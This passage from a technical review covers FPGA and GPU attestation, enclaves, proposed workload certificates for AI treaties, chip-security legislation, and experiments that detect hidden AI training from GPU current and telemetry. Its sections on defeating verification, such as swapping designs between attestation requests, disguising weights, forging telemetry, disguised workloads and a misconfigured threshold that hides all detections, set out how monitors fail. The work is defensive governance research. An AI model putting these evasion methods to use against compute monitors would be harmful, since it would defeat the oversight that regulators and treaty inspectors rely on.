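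The provider takes the larger risk, because its secret rules end up on a computer that a stranger owns. Panoff and colleagues acknowledge that the owner might recover secrets by physically measuring the machine or tapping the connections between its parts, and suggest that providers insist on hardware that resists this. DS+DLD can show that a design passed the provider's checks, but it assumes those checks can detect malicious circuitry, which no published scanner does reliably.

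### Evidence from the chip

DS+DLD controls what a chip loads. Later, someone such as a customer about to send medical records may want evidence of what the chip holds now, which remote attestation is meant to provide. Altera distinguishes attestation, which can take place at any time, from authentication, in which the chip checks a bitstream before accepting it.

In Altera's chips, the evidence is produced by the Secure Device Manager, a controller separate from the programmable logic. Under Intel's *Platform Attestation* instructions, the developer first uses the design software to generate a manifest of reference values for a particular bitstream. The developer then loads the design, and a verifier program enrols the chip by having it create certificates for its identity and firmware. After a reload, the verifier collects the certificates and requests evidence, which includes signed measurements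 of the bitstream. The chip passes if the certificates are genuine and the measurements match the manifest.

Besides the Attester, Verifier and Relying Party, Birkholz and colleagues define two supporting roles, which are easy to overlook but supply much of what the Verifier needs:

| Role | Task | Who does it for an Altera chip |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The chip |
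| Endorser | Vouches that the Attester's evidence is reliable | The manufacturer |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the values to compare with | Whoever generated the manifest |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | The chip owner's own software, or a service from Intel |
| Relying Party | Decides what to do with the result | For example, the customer with the medical records |

One organisation can fill several roles. If a cloud provider owned the chips and also ran the Verifier, its customers would rely on the provider's claims about its own machines. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a Relying Party in this position could ask the Verifier to attest itself first.

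The Verifier can prevent a chip from replaying an old report by sending a random number for the chip to sign along with its measurements. This proves that the chip signed the report after receiving the number, but the measurements may be older, because a device may take them at start-up and store them until somebody asks. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that a device's state can change immediately after it produces the report.

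Altera lists attestation for its Agilex 7 and Agilex 5 chips and for some Agilex 3 models. AWS and Azure rent out AMD chips, so their customers can't use this scheme.

### What a matching hash proves

Suppose a provider scans a bitstream, X, on Monday, finds nothing wrong, and records its hash. On Thursday, a chip signs a measurement containing the same hash. A verifier who trusts the chip's key can conclude that X is loaded on that chip, since it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same hash. But everything the verifier knows about what X does comes from Monday's scan. If that scan missed a power-wasting circuit, the hash will still match on Thursday even though the loaded design contains the circuit.

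Suppose another chip reports the hash of bitstream Y, which nobody has examined. The verifier can be just as sure that Y is loaded, but knows nothing about what Y does.

The record must also connect the scan to the right file. If the provider scanned a design checkpoint, the result applies to that checkpoint, which has a different hash from the bitstream, so someone has to vouch that the bitstream came from it. A provider that generates every bitstream itself can do this, but outsiders then have to trust the provider.

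### FPGA enclaves

Several research systems combine attestation with encryption to create an enclave on the FPGA. They are designed mainly to protect against the provider, which controls the shell and could load a different circuit to steal the customer's data.

*Salus*, by Zou, Li and colleagues (2024), most of them at Alibaba, uses the enclaves that cloud processors already have. A developer publishes a bitstream with an empty slot for a secret key, along with the bitstream's hash. The customer sends the expected hash to an enclave on the rented machine. The enclave fetches the bitstream, checks that its hash matches, and writes a fresh random key into the slot. The enclave then encrypts the bitstream with another key, which the manufacturer built into that particular chip and releases only to an enclave that has passed attestation. The provider's shell can pass the encrypted file to the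 chip but can't read it.

Once the chip has loaded the design, the enclave sends the design a random number. The design must return a code that can be calculated only with the secret key. A correct code shows that the whole design is the one the enclave prepared, because loading overwrites every part of the customer's region and nobody else has seen the key. The customer then gets a single report covering both the processor and the FPGA. An earlier system, SGX-FPGA, could send its report before anyone had attested the FPGA.

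In this scheme, the hash of the loaded bitstream differs from the published hash because the secret key makes every copy different. The link between the loaded bitstream and the original depends on the enclave, which checked the original and made the only change.

Zou and colleagues tested Salus on a Xilinx U200 board. Starting and attesting the FPGA took 18.8 seconds, about 73% of which was spent writing the keys into the bitstream. The challenge and its answer took 1.3 milliseconds. Five test applications ran between 1.17 and 15.64 times faster than in an SGX enclave on a processor, but that mostly reflects the benefit of using an FPGA. Compared with unprotected FPGA designs, protection added at most about 5% to the running time of the three applications the team tested this way.

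However, Salus needs a loading circuit that commercial chips don't yet have. The shell can normally read back the configuration of the customer's region, including the secret key, so the manufacturer would have to release a version of the circuit with readback disabled. Zou and colleagues say that earlier FPGA enclaves have the same weakness.

Zhao and colleagues avoid processor enclaves, partly because of SGX's record. Their system, ShEF, uses the security processor inside the FPGA and adds a customisable "Shield" around the customer's circuit that encrypts the data going in and out. On AWS F1 machines, the Shield took up 3.1% to 11% of the chip and increased running time by 0% to 122%, depending on the application and how much protection it needed. Zhao and colleagues say that ShEF relies only on security features that FPGAs already have. Zou and colleagues dispute this, arguing that ShEF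 needs an extra processor and a private key embedded during manufacturing, which ordinary cloud FPGAs lack.

Neither system checks whether the design is harmful. Zhao and colleagues leave attacks on the provider out of their threat model and argue that the shell already protects against malicious users. Zou and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks and argue that the provider has a strong business reason to prevent them. Both arguments are weak here, because a provider like AWS relies mainly on inspection to stop a harmful design before it runs, and it can't inspect an encrypted bitstream. Salus also reads the chip's identity number through a type of built-in block that AWS now refuses.

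More recent work still concentrates on the customer's side. In *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks* (2025), a server releases the key to a customer's bitstream only after it has attested the system that will load it and checked the bitstream's checksum and signature. In *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026), a developer can authorise many FPGAs from different manufacturers at once, while the cloud provider forwards encrypted files without holding any of the keys. The paper compares its scheme with earlier ones on nine security capabilities, which do not include screening for harmful circuits.

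### Data, later changes and purpose

A scheme that checked a design and attested the loaded copy would still cover only the configuration, not the data that arrive afterwards. FPGA enclaves make those data harder to examine because they are built to hide customers' inputs from the provider.

The configuration can also change after loading. Salus verifies a design as the chip loads it, and Zou and colleagues leave later replacement to future work. A verifier can ask for new evidence every hour, but somebody could swap in another design after one request and restore the approved one before the next. More frequent requests leave less time for a swap but don't rule it out. For that, the verifier would also need a trustworthy record of every load, or some other assurance that nobody could reconfigure the chip between requests.

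Frost's *Security*, a technology brief from Altera, lists three questions that attestation helps answer: whether this is the expected FPGA, whether it holds the expected bitstream, and whether it has the expected security settings. Attestation doesn't show what the expected bitstream is for, so someone else has to work that out. How much a matching hash reveals about the chip's use depends on the circuit. If an engineer has examined bitstream X and found that it can only compress video, a match is good evidence that the chip is not training a neural network, but if X is a general-purpose matrix multiplier, a match rules out almost no uses.

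## Proposals for attesting AI workloads

Most large AI models run on GPUs or similar chips, which raise the problem of the general-purpose multiplier on a much larger scale. The manufacturer fixes a GPU's circuits, so customers don't submit a design for the provider to scan. To learn what the chip is doing, a verifier has to examine the program, the model's weights and the data.

The weights and data in an AI workload are harder to attest than a bitstream, which normally stays the same until someone replaces it. Training changes the weights at every step, so a hash taken at the start soon stops matching. Training data may keep arriving for weeks, and once a model is in use, its data include prompts that nobody can know in advance.

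A cloud provider screens FPGA designs to protect its own machines from customers. Most proposals for attesting AI workloads are meant to let a government or treaty body check the company or state that owns the chips. Unlike a cloud customer, that owner can physically open the server.

### What a GPU reports about itself

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, offers attestation as part of confidential computing, its name for a trusted execution environment that includes the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each GPU has a private signing key, fused into its silicon at the factory, which software cannot read. To run a secret model on a rented machine, a customer first starts a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU shields from the owner of the hardware. The GPU signs a report about itself, and the CPU adds measurements of the virtual machine.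 NVIDIA's attestation service compares this evidence with reference values. If they match, the customer can release the key that decrypts the model.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the service reports about each GPU. The latest version has 31 entries, and more than half concern the validity of certificates and reference files. The others cover the following:

| Subject | What the report contains |
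|---|---|
| Identity | The GPU's model, a unique identifier and the firmware's manufacturer |
| Control software | The versions of the driver and of the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the card |
| Integrity | Whether the GPU's measurements match the reference values |
| Settings | Whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on |
| Freshness | Whether the report contains the random number that the verifier sent |
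| Connections | Optionally, identifiers for links to the switches that join GPUs |

None of the entries identifies the program, the weights or the data, or counts the operations performed. NVIDIA says GPU attestation is meant to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. Attestation also typically happens only once, at start-up, so a GPU that passes could run many different programs before anyone asks for another report.

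The processor's part of the evidence can fill some of this gap. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on credible records of how a model was trained. In EQTY's approach, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine first loads, along with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data that the machine loads later for training. An auditor with the complete logs can check them against the signatures. Such a record is hard to fake, but it covers only the work that the developer chose to run this way, so the developer could train another model without recording it.

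Outsiders must also place a lot of trust in NVIDIA. In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, NVIDIA is the Endorser, supplies the reference values and usually runs the Verifier. Intel's own service combines processor and GPU evidence in one result, but it sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, finds that most of the system's components are closed, either built into the GPU or distributed only as compiled programs. This matters little to a company that already trusts NVIDIA's chips, but a rival state would have good reason to object.

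### Workload certificates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips certify the work itself. States might agree, for example, to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them widely, and each would then need to confirm which models the others had trained and tested. The proposal covers only the use of thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, so it does not apply to smaller users. It calls the party under inspection the Prover and the inspector the Verifier.

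The scheme depends on secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software then handles each job as follows:

1. The Prover loads the job with a declaration in a fixed format. The declaration gives the type of job, either training or inference (running a finished model), and the places where the weights, training data and users' data will be. The code needs no separate declaration because the Prover has to load it anyway.
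2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the data moving through the chips. In training, for example, chips repeatedly exchange results to update the weights, so the declared weights should be involved in those exchanges.
3. The software checks that the model, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as an acceptable score on a safety test.
4. The chip signs a certificate of the results.

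The second and third steps can also happen later. In that case, the software would sign a log, and the Verifier would analyse it inside a trusted execution environment or on a cluster that both sides trust. The Verifier might receive only a "pass" or "fail", which would protect the Prover's secrets.

The second step is the hardest. A dishonest Prover could disguise weights as something else, so the software can't assume that whatever leaves the cluster under a model's name is really that model. Baker and colleagues list this check as an unsolved research problem.

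Certificates also reveal nothing about jobs that never produced one. The proposal has four ways to look for undeclared use, which a Verifier could combine:

- The chips keep a count of their certificates in storage that the Prover can't edit, so the Verifier would notice a missing one.
- The chips stay powered and keep the certificates in memory, with evidence that nobody has restarted them.
- The Verifier adds up the computing time on all the certificates and compares it with the time the chips were available.
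- The chips lose some of their functions unless they regularly receive confirmation that their certificates have arrived.

The first three proposals work only for chips that the Verifier knows about. To find a secret data centre, states would need other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, encouraging whistleblowers or using their intelligence agencies. A chip that needed a licence to work would be less useful in a secret data centre, but only if its owner couldn't disable the restriction.

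The comparison of computing time is called compute accounting:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours available − verified chip-hours

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips available for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the Verifier can account for 6.9 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the remaining 300,000 chip-hours are enough for about 4.3 × 10^23 operations, or about 4% of the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25. But 23 data centres with the same gap could almost reach it together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one, so the Verifier may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

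### Re-running the work and reading the code

Compute accounting works only if the declared jobs are real. Under both proposals, the Verifier would test this by re-running part of the work. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. The Verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the resulting weights roughly match the later checkpoint. For inference, the Verifier re-runs a random sample of prompts.

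The Verifier can detect widespread falsification by repeating a small random sample of the training. If 5% of the segments between checkpoints are false, the chance that 60 random segments are all genuine is 0.95^60, or about 5%. In a run of 10,000 segments, those 60 make up only 0.6% of the training. But if only one of the 10,000 is false, the same sample will miss it more than 99% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment.

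The Verifier also needs to know that the Prover could not have produced the same record without doing the declared work. Possible safeguards include starting weights and a data order that the Verifier can confirm are random, and a test of whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was just trained on. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but note that they have had only limited testing. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

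Honest results may also differ slightly because they depend on the type of chip and on random variations in how it runs. Controlling this variation seems to add little overhead during inference. In training, the Verifier may have to estimate how much variation is normal.

Neither side will want to hand its models to the other for re-running. *Mechanisms* proposes a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the models, but calls this "a tall order". It also suggests giving the Verifier temporary access to the Prover's code, which would provide correctly labelled examples for recognising jobs from external signs such as power use.

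Code review can also help expose jobs that only appear to do the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that training code has the expected structure, with one part that calculates the model's error and another that adjusts the weights to reduce it. The Verifier could also try to formally prove properties of the code or have an AI model inspect it. To check the data, the Verifier could look for unusual statistical patterns or trace a random sample back to its origin. Each method has limits, and formal proofs, for example, may force engineers to write code in a restrictive style.

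Some checks don't require understanding the job. *Mechanisms* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's input and output text, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during distributed training. An inspector could confirm this arrangement without seeing any code. The arrangement would make a large training run inefficient, but it wouldn't show what the model was being used for.

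### A separate processor inside a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, in which a separate "guarantee processor" does the checking. This processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, with access to the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

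The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records and sign a claim that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce rules, for example by blocking large unlicensed training runs. The chip's owner alone might set the rules, or changes might need the approval of several states. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

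A separate processor can be small, simple and open to public inspection, while the design of the AI chip stays secret. The processor still needs enough computing power to check samples of the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the system into new chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from frontier AI development. Changing the designs would take one to four years of that, and the rest is the time it would take for older chips to become uncompetitive. Adding the system to existing machines would be faster, and *Mechanisms* estimates that one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. One option is to replace the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. However,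 an attacker may find added parts easier to disconnect than built-in ones.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", though early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. The ratings for verification are:

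| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Licences with remote attestation, using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Licences with remote attestation that can resist a hostile state | Requires research and development |
| Workload attestation in a trusted execution environment | Requires research and development |
| Proof of training through logs and re-running | Requires research and development |
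| FlexHEG | Requires research and development |
| Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

In-person inspection is the only method that Ansari considers ready. *Mechanisms* argues that inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspectors can't watch continuously, and a large data centre contains far more chips than they can examine one by one.

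Ansari based the ratings on published literature and chose the more cautious assessment when sources disagreed. This is reasonable for a policy guide, but some ratings rely on descriptions of products that have since changed.

### From one GPU to a full cluster

One outdated statement concerns scale. Ansari writes that GPU confidential computing does not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, citing the April 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues. NVIDIA's own documents show that this is no longer true:

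| GPU generation | GPUs protected together | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8, in a special mode | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin | 72 | Inside the protected area |

NVIDIA (2025) documented the special mode for Hopper in release notes in August 2025, eight months before Ansari's paper. A discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, explains that this mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, so a strict reader might not count it. That objection does not apply to Blackwell, for which NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list support for several B200 GPUs at once, provided they all belong to the same virtual machine. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single unit, according to NVIDIA.

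On the optimistic view, each hardware generation extends the protection further with little loss of speed. When NVIDIA turned on confidential computing for a large language model on its B300 machines, text throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. The test covered only inference, so the slowdown for training could be different.

Ansari's broader concern still holds, because large training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 of the new racks, and a verifier would need evidence that the racks had worked together as declared. A talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, covered NVIDIA's solution for several machines, but still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

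Checking workloads from outside the chips is also difficult at this scale. Baker and colleagues consider devices that would record network traffic and compare it with the declared job. At around 100 gigabytes per second, a device would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds, so it would have to record samples or analyse the traffic as it passed. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from the recordings that a cluster ran only the declared code.

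### Owners with physical access

Ansari argues that verification can work without tamper-proof chips, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency follows a similar principle when it monitors nuclear material. A state laboratory might be able to open and alter a chip, but altering thousands would be too expensive. Ansari worries more about a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

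Baker and colleagues are less confident in today's chips. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Many of the experts they interviewed recommended a region of the chip devoted entirely to security, which leading AI chips lack. A software update usually can't fix a hardware flaw, so states might have to replace millions of chips if one were found. Baker and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that existing features will turn out to be secure enough.

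In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access could undermine widely used trusted execution environments, and manufacturers responded that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. Ansari notes that confidential computing generally excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model, and Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA did not claim to protect against them.

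The same chip may therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another. A company that rents GPUs mainly needs protection from a provider with a reputation to lose, while a treaty body has to consider an owner with a laboratory, plenty of time and a strong motive. Petrie and Aarne think that attestation based on existing hardware may be sufficient for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For international agreements, they would add tamper-evident seals, intelligence gathering and independent sensors.

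### From code to purpose

Even a perfectly secure chip can only certify facts about a computation, not its purpose. Baker and colleagues argue that an agreement doesn't have to mention purpose. It can set technical rules, such as a limit on training operations or a required test score, and a verifier who knows which model, data and code the Prover used can check whether the rules were followed. This makes verification much more manageable, and it is probably the strongest argument for workload certificates.

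The hard part is then writing the rules. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on operations or a benchmark score may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. Ansari points out that developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less computation, so a limit that separates dangerous models from harmless ones today may not do so in a few years.

Inference is harder still, because the same model can help a chemist with a medicine or a poison. A certificate could show that a particular model answered a particular set of prompts, but someone would still have to examine the prompts, or require safeguards in the model and certify that they were on. *Mechanisms* adds that the science of testing models is at an early stage. A verifier might therefore confirm that a test ran as agreed and still learn little about how dangerous the model is.

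### What carries over from FPGAs

In the flexHEG proposal, Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee processor's logic on FPGAs, which would make the FPGAs trusted components rather than devices to be screened. The public could inspect the configuration, and the chip's regular structure might make hidden alterations easier to spot. Users could also load different configurations that do the same job, making it harder to plan a hidden alteration in advance.

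Any further comparison with FPGA screening is an inference that does not appear in these papers. The clearest difference is that GPU customers normally bring finished programs instead of leaving the last build step to the provider, so signed logs or re-running the workload must connect what someone checked with what runs.

Secrecy causes the same conflict here as with encrypted bitstreams. NVIDIA now offers confidential computing on whole servers, with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted area. This protects an AI company's model but also prevents the provider from inspecting the workload.

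An AI model that inspects code could also do poorly on unfamiliar examples, as the FPGA classifiers did. Only a test on kinds of deception missing from its training would show how serious this weakness was.

### What the law asks for

Existing rules on computing power do not require workload attestation, at least in the three jurisdictions that Ansari reviewed. The EU's threshold relies on figures that developers report themselves, as did a 2023 US executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. None of the three set up an independent technical check of the reported figures.

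The closest US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarises the possible requirements as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a version of the act offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In it, "attestation" means a statement by an organisation about where the chips are and who controls them, rather than a signed report from a chip. A US company or another approved organisation would periodically confirm that all the chips were accounted for. The location option would have a chip exchange signals with trusted servers, whose response times limit how far away the chip can be, but neither method would reveal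 what the chips compute.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound and applies equally to workload inspections.

Even tracking a chip's location is contentious. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster said that NVIDIA had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill was then one of three chip security bills that might be added to the Senate's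 defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department would have to begin annual studies two years after the act became law. The studies would cover possible improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips. But the act could not be read as ordering the department to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. Its requirements also would not apply to chips inside the United States.

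## Identifying AI workloads from physical measurements

Attestation reports and workload certificates come from hardware that belongs to the party under inspection. An owner who subverted a chip could make it sign a false report, and an inspector who saw only the report would not notice. But a chip can't compute without drawing power, and the way it draws power depends on what it is doing. An inspector could therefore attach a sensor and compare its readings with the declared work. This is similar to using voltage sensors to detect attacks on an FPGA, except that the sensor belongs to the inspector and sits outside the chip.

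### Signals and what they require

The most direct signal is the current flowing into a single GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) argue in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator can fake the readings a GPU reports about itself, but does not control a probe that the inspector owns. To use such a probe, the inspector needs physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on the site. A power meter on a facility's main power cable is easier to install, but it records only the total power used by everything in the building.

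NVIDIA's GPUs also keep counters of their own power draw, temperature, memory use and the like, which software can read without slowing the chip or needing extra equipment. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress these counters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) sets three conditions for trusting them when the operator owns the hardware. The operator must be unable to alter the readings at their source, a hardware key must sign them on their way to the inspector, and secure boot must protect the monitoring software. These conditions require trusted hardware, which outside sensors are meant to make unnecessary.

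Monfared and colleagues try to do without it. Their inspector sends the GPU a random problem and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy or its memory is full. They present the timings as rough signs of use, not proof. The inspector also can't tell from a late answer what the chip was busy with, and the tests use some of the operator's computing time.

Network traffic is a third possibility, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates. *How to Catch a GPU* says this traffic stays inside the cluster, so an inspector needs access to the cluster to measure it. Baker and colleagues say that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, and that taps between servers would be easier to install but would capture less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of classifying workloads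 by the traffic inside a server as medium, but says this probably would not distinguish training from inference, since both split their work among several chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes instead using taps to preserve evidence, so that the work can be classified later. A device would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and the inspector could later pick records to check in a secure facility. The operator would have to store all the data that was hashed and accept physical monitoring of the site to ensure that no cable bypassed the device.

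### The supply-current experiment

An inspector can interpret these signals by training a classifier on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work, or by recording only the permitted work and flagging anything that doesn't resemble it. In November 2026, Kimpson tested the second approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

The experiment used one NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU. A Rogowski coil, which clamps around a cable and senses changes in the current, measured the GPU's auxiliary power supply about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, covering idle time, inference, training and non-AI computing. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The test included disguised workloads.

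The permitted work consisted of idle time and the two stages of inference. These are prefill, in which the model reads a prompt, and decode, in which it writes the answer piece by piece. The analysis has four steps:

1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, such as how strongly the current fluctuates at different frequencies. None of them depends on the overall size of the current.
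2. An isolation forest learns what the permitted windows look like. It splits the data at random, again and again. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
3. Separate recordings of permitted work set the threshold, at a score that 5% of their windows exceed.
4. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. The windows overlap, with a new one starting every second.

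The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, although Kimpson had fitted it only to permitted work. Kimpson also used the recordings behind that figure to develop the method, so the result is not fully independent.

The test of continuous monitoring is stronger in this respect, because it used a separate day's recordings. Those recordings included 192 episodes, each between five seconds and four minutes long, in which training shared the GPU's time with permitted inference. Kimpson left out four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds. For 47 of the 188, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detections only if the monitor had flagged at most a fifth of the windows between episodes, but they are still weaker evidence than alarms that started during an episode.

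In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm.

These results depend on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson included only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. An inspector would notice this failure. A subtler mistake was to leave idle time out of the data used to fit the model but include it in the data used to set the threshold. The unfamiliar idle windows scored high and raised the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to work perfectly.

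If the reference recordings include prohibited work, the monitor can likewise miss such work without showing any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to make sure that the operator can't train a model while they record. They should also test the monitor on known training work. In such a test, the working monitor flagged all the ordinary training, and the one with the faulty threshold flagged 0.17%. A monitor that passes may still miss other hidden work that looks more like the permitted kind.

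The recordings should also span several days. In a smaller check, a reference made from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of its own run.

Kimpson lists many other limitations. Frontier training uses many GPUs, and nobody has shown that the method works with one probe on several of them. A real operator might serve dozens of models under changing demand, and the inspector would have to record every kind of declared work. The disguises were not adapted to the detector, though a determined operator would adapt them. The probe also did not measure the current that the GPU draws through its slot in the computer.

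### How many alarms an inspector would face

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare, but a data centre may have thousands of GPUs. If the same rate held for each of 10,000 independent GPUs, the number of false alarms would be:

alarms per day = GPUs × 24 ÷ hours per alarm

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000

This is about 19 alarms a minute, far too many for inspectors to investigate one by one.

However, a rate estimated from a single alarm is very uncertain. If alarms occur at random at a steady rate, the usual 95% interval for one observed alarm runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 expected alarms. For 10,000 GPUs, that is about 700 to 150,000 false alarms a day.

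The kind of work also matters. The single alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time, which made up about 95% of the declared work on the test day. The other 0.475 hours were decode and produced no alarms. Kimpson puts the 95% upper bound for decode at 6.3 alarms an hour, or 1.5 million a day for 10,000 busy GPUs. The true rate could be far lower, but half an hour of recording is too little to establish that. The test day included no prefill.

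An inspector could cope with many more false alarms by looking for groups of them. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, 27,000 a day would put only about three GPUs in alarm at any moment, and a training run on 1,000 GPUs would stand out. But this assumes false alarms are independent. A software update or a new type of customer request could change the current on thousands of GPUs at once, which would look much like a large hidden job.

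Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured the false positive rate of power-based training detection. Such figures now exist, but they come from a single GPU or from simulations.

### Where the experiments agree and clash

Two other experiments from 2026 used the first approach, a classifier trained on labelled examples. Both used random forests. The table compares them with Kimpson's experiment.

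| | Signal | Hardware | Main result | Hardest disguised work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine on-chip counters, read once a second | Nine types of NVIDIA GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current | One H200 NVL | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Supply current | One H200 NVL | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | All 188 time-shared episodes detected |

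The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable because each experiment used different disguises. In the first two rows, the figures show how well the classifiers did on a kind of disguise that wasn't in their training data.

In all three experiments, ordinary training was easy to recognise. This is because inference only runs data forward through the model, while training also runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update especially recognisable, probably because it is limited by memory speed, which leaves the chip's arithmetic units less active.

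Their probe took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still 94.6% when they kept only one reading in 256. They tested 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The 97% and 94.6% figures are for models that the forest had not trained on, whereas the 48–88% for disguised work is for models that it had trained on in other recordings.

Rahman and Tajdari have the broadest evidence, with 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours of recordings. Their classifier had a false positive rate of 3.06%. When they trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% whichever type was left out. Training on a single type worked much less well, and classifiers trained on one consumer GPU often did worse than random guessing on data-centre chips.

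More detailed counters can distinguish finer categories. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system, WAVE, that told families of inference work apart with 87–93% accuracy. But collecting its data increased the running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether a classifier trained in one place will work in another. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published data and tested them on the new recordings. Both correctly identified all the ordinary training. The one also trained on disguised work labelled every prefill window as training, while the other did so for only 2.4% of prefill windows but completely missed one disguised run. The prefill errors are surprising because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples were all prefill-style work.

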